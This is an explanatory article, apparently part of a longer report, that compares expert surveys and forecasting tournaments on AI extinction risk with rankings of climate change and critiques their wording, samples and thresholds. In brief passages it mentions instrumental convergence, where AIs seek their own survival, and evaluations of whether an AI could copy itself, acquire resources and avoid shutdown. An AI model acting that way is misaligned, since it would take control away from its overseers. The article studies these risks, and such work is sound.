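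Researchers' expectations about timing have changed more. In 2016 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2023 that date was 2047, and by December 2024 it was 2042. An earlier arrival would leave less time to make the systems safe, which makes the problem more urgent even if the estimated probability of disaster has hardly changed.

All these answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The respondents hadn't seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, or the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so the 10% doesn't measure what researchers think now. The figure might have risen since, because the systems are more capable and have misbehaved in public, or fallen, because people have used them for longer without a catastrophe.

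Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents favoured more or much more research on AI safety, up from about half in 2016. When AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace grew from 5% to 9%.

### Does the wording make people more worried?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

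Grace replies that half the respondents saw a list of everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. She also points out that the median is 5% or 10% on every version of the question. The objection about the assumption doesn't matter much, because the later questions leave out the assumption and the answers are no lower.

But other features of the wording do matter. In 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment by itself, the mean was 16.2%. Almost any case of extinction or disempowerment would seem to count as extremely bad, so the second figure shouldn't be much higher. A few respondents may think that humans could lose control for good and still live well, or that weaker AI could cause the disaster. More probably, people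 give a disaster a higher number when it is the only outcome they are asked about. This supports Dietterich's broader complaint, though a mean of 9% is still not reassuring.

The variant about control has a similar problem. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median answer was 10% for this variant and 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the groups were assigned at random and should have been similar. The median may have been higher for the variant because naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

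Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. The two descriptions are of nearly the same event, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so wide. If wording can shift dates this much, it alone could easily explain a difference between 5% and 10%.

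A 2023 forecasting study found an even larger effect. One group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Perhaps people who write "5%" often mean "very unlikely", and would choose a tiny number if the format suggested one.

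Grace doubts that researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny chance. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also argues that this theory can't explain the other answers, since a person who writes 50% can't mean something minuscule. Her first argument is the weaker one, because people in the forecasting study apparently did choose ordinary percentages when they had no examples of rare events to compare with, and some AI researchers may do the same. However, she says she knows of only one study that has found this effect, and nobody has shown that the tiny numbers are more accurate than the large ones.

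### Did worried researchers reply more often?

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is.

Grace makes a good case that selection bias isn't huge. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so the extinction questions can't have made many people quit. Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which roughly limits how many could be AI safety specialists. Among people who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", the median estimate was still 5%.

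She also compared groups that replied at different rates. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make the published figures too low.

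None of this rules out a moderate bias. Dietterich, a sceptic, looked at the questions and left, and about 15% of those who opened the survey in 2023 left without answering any. In 2024 AI Impacts let people explain why they were declining. Of the twelve who did, two said they wanted to prevent the consequences of this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive is.

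Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to reply in 2024. Their true share of the field would then be about 41%, not 51%, and the field's median estimate would be below 10%. If they were three times as likely to reply, their true share would be about 26%. So a modest response bias could explain the apparent rise since 2023, but the bias would have to be enormous for such concern to be rare.

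### Had the respondents thought about it?

Many of the respondents had barely considered the question before AI Impacts asked it. Some of them still said 5%, which supports Grace's argument about who replied, but 5% may just be what people say when they have no idea.

People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, which suggests that the worry doesn't disappear on reflection. But this doesn't show that reflection causes worry, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to spend time thinking about it.

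Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

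Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. A sceptic could reply that people who reject a theory seldom learn its vocabulary, just as few astronomers can explain the twelve houses of astrology. Still, his survey shows that many experts who dismiss the danger haven't examined the argument for it. However, 78% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people unfamiliar with the theory aren't always indifferent to the danger.

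Grace calls the answers rough estimates and doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts. She says they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do refute it. No survey of this kind can settle whether anyone can give a meaningful probability for an event without precedent.

### Few researchers name extinction as their main worry

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them describe their concerns in their own words. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The team member who did most of the coding says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' worries are "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded than the extinction narratives suggest".

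The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more, day to day, about faked videos. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns in its 2024 survey, when it asked researchers which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The most common answer was false information, such as deepfakes (83% of respondents), followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%). Powerful AI with badly chosen goals concerned 46%.

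The London survey also has weaknesses. Grace, who runs the rival survey and so isn't a neutral judge, says that only 4% of the people contacted replied, that the organisers discarded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and that they didn't report any effort to measure non-response bias. The London team also sorted thousands of answers by hand and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. Even so, a correction would have to be very large to turn 3% into a majority.

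The London result matters for setting priorities because it suggests that if AI researchers controlled a fund for reducing AI's harms, many would spend it first on problems that already exist. They might be wrong to do so, but anyone who cites AI researchers as authorities on extinction should also mention that few of them give it top priority.

### AI safety leaders and people inside the companies

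People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%.

The safety leaders' median was two and a half times that of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024, even though their question had a deadline and the general AI Impacts question didn't. A deadline should lower the answer, so the two groups probably differ by more than the figures suggest. Some of the difference may also come from the 14 months between the surveys.

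This gap has two obvious explanations, and the survey can't separate them. Safety leaders have studied the dangers for years, so they may know something that ordinary machine learning researchers don't. But people seldom make a career of preventing a disaster they think won't happen, so a survey of safety leaders would produce high estimates even if the danger were small.

The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high.

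Palisade found its interviewees at AI companies through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from these companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. This makes it hardest to establish the typical opinion of the researchers who know the newest systems best.

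### Newer answers, from people and from machines

The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

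These results can't show whether the median of 10% has moved, because "a major risk to humanity" is a vague phrase and finding something plausible doesn't give it a probability. The same respondents were fairly hopeful overall, with 48.5% expecting AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and 9.7% expecting it to be extremely negative.

They did take self-improvement seriously, and 26.2% thought AI systems could already improve themselves. In 2016, half of AI Impacts' respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, was probably wrong. The idea has clearly become less far-fetched to researchers, though the questions and samples differ too much to measure the change.

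Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than for human researchers. The models learned from text that people wrote, probably including reports of the surveys themselves, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, so it would be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts. Kauk also says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

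### Did anyone ask about climate change?

None of these surveys reported a comparison between AI and climate change. AI Impacts asks only about the effects of AI. The 72% of its respondents who said society should give AI safety research a higher priority were comparing that with the priority it has now, and they didn't have to say what should get less. The London researchers described what worried them about AI, so even an answer about data centres' electricity use wouldn't rank AI against climate change.

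AI Impacts didn't ask AI researchers about the risk from climate change, so its survey can't show how they compare the two. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity might give climate change 0.1%, or 20%. The surveys of climate scientists don't provide a comparable estimate either, because they covered temperatures rather than extinction.

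## What do forecasting tournaments and structured panels find?

In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, such as who will win an election. Both groups gave their estimates in a tournament where participants argued with one another for months, whereas AI Impacts' respondents filled in a questionnaire alone. Two panels have since asked about disasters much smaller than extinction, and most of their probability estimates are higher. None of these projects has published a probability that climate change will wipe out humanity.

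### How did the tournament work?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and dangerous pathogens.

The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the planning in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). After Covid, he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that some people claimed to have predicted a pandemic, but the two couldn't find a systematic survey of what a large group had expected. They then spent about six months defining terms, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

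The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

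Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that run past 2030. Participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and the most accurate of these predictions score highest. This gives people a reason to think hard about a distant event, but it rewards the truth only if the other participants are roughly right. The institute also offered money for persuasive explanations.

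The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that possibly nothing in recorded history qualifies, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed people over decades. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it would count as extinction even if a few people survived.

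### What probabilities did the two groups give?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Hadshar reports the median answers for AI alone, including only AI specialists in the expert group.

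| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave people alive in bunkers and on islands, but an AI might look for survivors. Participants who doubted this pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them.

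The experts' 3% is lower than the 5–10% that AI researchers typically give in the AI Impacts surveys, but the questions differ. The tournament set a deadline of 2100 and didn't count permanent disempowerment, both of which should lower the estimate.

The 3% also comes from only 29 people. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. According to a passage of the full report quoted by a commenter on the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members were already worried about extinction from AI. The experts' median may reflect who signed up as much as what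 AI experts in general believe.

### Why did the experts give higher numbers?

Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. They disagreed more about nuclear war, where experts gave about 0.5% and superforecasters 0.07%, and the gap on AI was similar in proportion. Karger had thought he might find that experts simply exaggerate the dangers they study, but their agreement with superforecasters on causes outside human control persuaded him that exaggeration couldn't fully explain the gaps.

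So the groups agreed where there was a long record to consult and disagreed where there wasn't. According to Astral Codex Ten, they also roughly agreed about how much the planet will warm, which isn't surprising because scientists have modelled it extensively. For unprecedented events, forecasters have to rely on a general sense of how fragile the world is. The answers fit this explanation, because participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

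The two groups also differed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this accounts for only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%, still six times as high. Without that assumption, their medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% and 2%.

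A sceptic about AI risk can point out that participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's answers, gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, who numbered only five, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts overall. Superforecasters did well at predicting other people's answers mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That could explain their scores without making them better at forecasting the year 2100.

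The disagreement about probability had little effect on what people wanted to fund. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among extinction risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the time, which is a reason to spend the next dollar there even if another danger is bigger.

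### Did anyone ask about extinction from climate change?

The tournament apparently did not cover climate change. The institute's announcement describes it as covering nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. Hadshar's table of results has rows for those three, for natural causes and for the total, but none for climate change.

Karger makes this less clear by including climate change when he lists the core questions about risk. When Rodriguez asks for the results, he gives figures only for AI, nuclear war and causes outside human control. In listing climate change, he was probably thinking of the tournament's other climate questions, which asked about temperature, hydrogen, carbon capture and renewable electricity. One reader of the announcement said he would have expected climate change to come first and asked where it ranked. Another reader replied with a link to a different organisation's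 page.

The superforecasters' missing estimate for climate change can't be worked out by subtraction. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, and their median for all causes was 1%. But medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and the forecasters may have included some risk from technologies nobody has invented yet in their total.

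The total for all causes sets an upper limit on the estimate for climate change. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% can't consistently put the risk from climate change any higher, so at least half of the superforecasters, if they were consistent, put it at 1% or less. The experts' total of 6% is a much looser limit.

Williams reports one question close to the subject, in which participants estimated the chance that world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Both groups said 2–3% by 2050 and around 6% by 2100. Such a fall would cause a far worse famine than the simultaneous maize failures that Kemp and colleagues describe. But most of the teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, and some forecasters mentioned climate change as one of several others.

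### Why didn't debate bring the groups together?

Very few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and even with money on offer for persuading others.

Participants blamed the format for some of this. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as when AI would become dangerous. Others complained in comments on the announcement that they had to argue in slow written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous participants. One said replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he had been thinking. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

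McCluskey also had trouble convincing people that AI deserved a closer look. Many superforecasters suspected that the recent progress was another round of hype, and in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, he had little evidence to show them. But new evidence doesn't seem to have helped much. The institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their original forecasts.

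In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a better format to see whether it would produce more agreement. Half of the 22 participants were very worried about AI and half were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The question was about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

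The worried group's median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate didn't cause all of the drop in the worried group's median. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

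The participants also looked for questions whose answers could settle the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about one.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe harm covered more than extinction, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics'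 was 2450.

This matters for Hinton's comparison because his claim was about urgency. A sceptic who expects AI to take over in 2450 can agree that it is extremely dangerous and still think that climate change needs attention first. Not all the sceptics drew that conclusion. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high.

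The institute traces much of the disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction would be very surprising. The worried group looked instead at what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both views have historical precedents, and the difficulty is deciding which precedents apply to AI.

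Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not be around to be embarrassed if they were wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

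People probably did behave like this to some extent. But the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything extreme for 2024. It is harder to justify overestimating how worried other people were.

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Overall, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

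Despite this overall tie, both groups greatly underestimated AI progress on some questions, and the superforecasters, who had the better forecasting records, underestimated it more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three standard tests of AI systems (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading), superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

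They made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress, and here the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was about 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of about 32 and 60.

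These two technologies are only part of climate policy, and the results might have been different for solar panels. Still, removing carbon from the air is one of the few ways to bring temperatures back down after they overshoot a target. Forecasters who repeated the errors of 2022 would predict AI progress too late and help from climate technologies like these too early.

The accuracy check is also some reason to be cautious about forecasting in general. Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, which assume either that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events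 that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probability they gave to disaster by 2100, so these results don't show who is right about extinction.

The superforecasters' record in this tournament was no better than the experts', and on AI it was worse. This weakens one popular argument for their lower estimates, that superforecasters deserve more trust because they have the better record. But someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that people will survive it. The superforecasters' median rose to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, which gives a rough idea of how much underestimating AI progress matters. Superforecasters who became convinced that AGI was coming soon might well go somewhat higher, but that correction alone wouldn't bring the group to the experts'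 6%.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. It includes how much global surface temperature will have risen and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have said so, and experts gave 9%.

### What did the 2026 panel say?

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, so respondents had seen that spring's AI systems but not the July attack on Hugging Face.

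One question used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one. The panel considered different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these probabilities:

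| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Forecasters of all opinions said faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

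To get a single probability from this table, a reader has to decide how fast AI is likely to improve. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get about 6% by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for the same kind of event in 2022, before they knew how quickly AI would advance. Different people answered, and the 2022 group included many who were already worried, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less concerned. But the panel's answers show no sharp rise in concern to match the rapid growth in AI's abilities.

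The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which gives an indirect comparison with climate change. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. The remaining third covered all other causes, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

An AI expert who expects rapid progress therefore probably thinks AI is more likely than climate change to kill a tenth of humanity. But these experts specialize in AI and may know little about famine or nuclear strategy. Some who gave AI a large share also argued that it is becoming part of every possible disaster, which makes it hard to say how much of the risk to attribute to AI.

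The figures the institute highlights for superforecasters and the public are for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

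The superforecasters were the most pessimistic group on this question, although superforecasters in 2022 had been much less worried than experts about extinction. They evidently think AI can do harm, but they doubt that harm on the scale of a plane crash or a power failure will grow until it kills a large part of humanity.

### What did 272 experts tell MIT?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports that experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI to have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030.

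The study used the Delphi method, surveying experts anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. In each round, experts gave ratings and reasons, saw what their peers had written, and could change their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in industry, universities, government and civil society, according to GlobeNewswire (2026). They rated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise, dividing their probability among five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

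These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
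| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts about a world that makes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The probabilities fell, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and AI pursuing goals that people didn't intend, the danger Hinton talks about most, fell by eight percentage points to 9%. The researchers deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

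Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, and an expert who commented on it mentioned the energy that large models use. To that extent, the study counts part of climate change as a risk from AI.

Adding the 18 probabilities together would give a misleading total, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could come under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons". The percentages are also averages, which the most worried experts pull upwards.

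### Would a hurricane count as a catastrophe?

"Catastrophic" means something much less severe in the Delphi study than in the tournament. In the Delphi study, an outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. The tournament's threshold is more than 800 times as many deaths, which is still far short of extinction.

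The financial threshold is lower still, and several recent storms have passed it. The US government estimates that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017 each did about $125 billion of damage, and that Hurricane Ian did more than $110 billion in 2022. Harvey was a terrible storm that killed roughly a hundred people, but it was not comparable to human extinction.

Three such hurricanes in the twenty years from 2005 to 2024 work out at 0.75 every five years. If they strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is

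1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53%

That is more than twice the probability the experts gave to the worst of the AI risks. By this standard, American hurricanes alone are a bigger catastrophic risk than AI with dangerous capabilities. (Hurricanes would happen without climate change, of course, so only part of their damage belongs in a comparison with AI.)

A threshold based on deaths gives a very different result. No storm on record has killed a million people, and the deadliest, the Bhola cyclone of 1970, killed perhaps 300,000 to 500,000. The European summer of 2026, which killed more than 50,000, wouldn't come close. The 2022 floods in Pakistan wouldn't pass either test. They affected about 33 million people and killed around 1,700, but the losses came to roughly $30 billion because the people who lost their homes and crops had so little to begin with. A dollar threshold is therefore much more likely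 to count disasters in rich places like Houston than in poor ones like Sindh.

Slower damage from climate change would also meet the death threshold for a catastrophe. The World Health Organization projects 250,000 extra deaths a year from 2030, or 1.25 million over five years. If the Delphi experts had accepted that projection and rated climate change over the 2030s by the same rules, they would have had to rate a catastrophe as nearly certain.

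Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify, and that the thresholds might not be equally severe. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether an expert was thinking of a $100 billion cyberattack, a million deaths or human extinction.

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says in the press release that the nuclear power or aviation industry would consider risks this high intolerable. He is right that no aviation regulator would accept a 10% chance of a million deaths, but coastal cities in the United States live with something like a 10% chance of losing $100 billion.

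## Who has ranked AI and climate change side by side?

Three large surveys published in 2026 put AI and climate change on the same list, but in different orders. Experts surveyed by the insurer AXA ranked AI higher, as did business respondents surveyed by Allianz, another insurer. The World Economic Forum's respondents were more worried about extreme weather, the closest item to climate change on its list. None of the three surveys covered extinction. The best-known comparison of the two as threats to humanity's survival is by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks AI is about a hundred times more likely than climate change to destroy humanity's future.

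### What did AXA ask?

For AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Each person chose five risks from a list of 20 and ranked them by potential impact over the next five to ten years, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026).

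Among the experts, "AI and big data" rose from fourth place to first, and climate change fell from first to second. Geopolitical, cyber and energy risks came next, as Infobae (2026) reports. The public kept climate change first in every age group, but AI rose from seventh to second.

In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), a first choice earned five points, a second choice four, and so on down to one. If AXA kept this system in 2026, a risk could rank first overall even if nobody thought it was the worst. For example, if four of ten voters put climate change first and the other six leave it out, it earns 20 points. If all ten put AI third, AI earns 30. This scoring is a poor way to detect fear of extinction because moderate worry among many people can outscore intense worry among a few.

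### Who are AXA's experts?

L'ADN reports that 89% of the experts work for AXA and that the rest come from its professional networks. In 2025 the share was 82%, and AXA noted that these employees included all kinds of staff, not only people with expertise in specific areas. Most of the employees worked in risk management.

These people see what goes wrong for AXA's customers, and an insurer has good reason to take climate change seriously because it pays for storm damage. That makes it interesting that they now rank AI higher. But they are neither AI researchers nor climate scientists, and the "experts" in a headline such as "Experts fear AI more than climate change" are mostly the staff of one insurance company.

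Experts' rankings also differ by region. European experts put geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third. In Italy, according to Libero Quotidiano's *FUTURE RISKS REPORT 2026* (2026), experts and the public both put climate change first, but experts put AI third and the public put it ninth. African experts had already ranked AI above climate change in 2025, though there were only 128 of them. These differences are large enough that a change in the regional mix of experts could alter the global ranking even if nobody changed their mind.

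### Did concern about AI really rise that much?

Both the panel of experts and the list of risks changed in 2026, and L'ADN warns readers to treat changes in rank with caution. AXA added one risk, social fragmentation, but the list still shrank from 25 risks in 2025 to 20, so at least six of the old categories must have been dropped or merged with others.

This matters because the 2025 list split technology worries across several categories. Besides "AI and big data", respondents could choose ethical risks of using technology, smart and autonomous systems, disruptive technologies, tech-related economic risks or the future of work. Someone worried about biased algorithms might have ranked "ethical risks" first and AI third, giving AI three points. Without the ethics category, the same person would probably rank AI first, giving it five.

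Some of the rise probably reflects a change in opinion, since AI also climbed in the public's ranking and Allianz found a large rise among a different group of people. But we can't tell from AXA's figures how much came from opinion and how much from the new list.

The rankings also change with the news. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release the previous November, AI rose from 14th to fourth among experts and from 19th to 11th among the public, according to AXA (2023). Pandemics displaced climate change at the top of the experts' list in 2020, during Covid, but had dropped out of the top ten by 2025, even though another pandemic remained possible.

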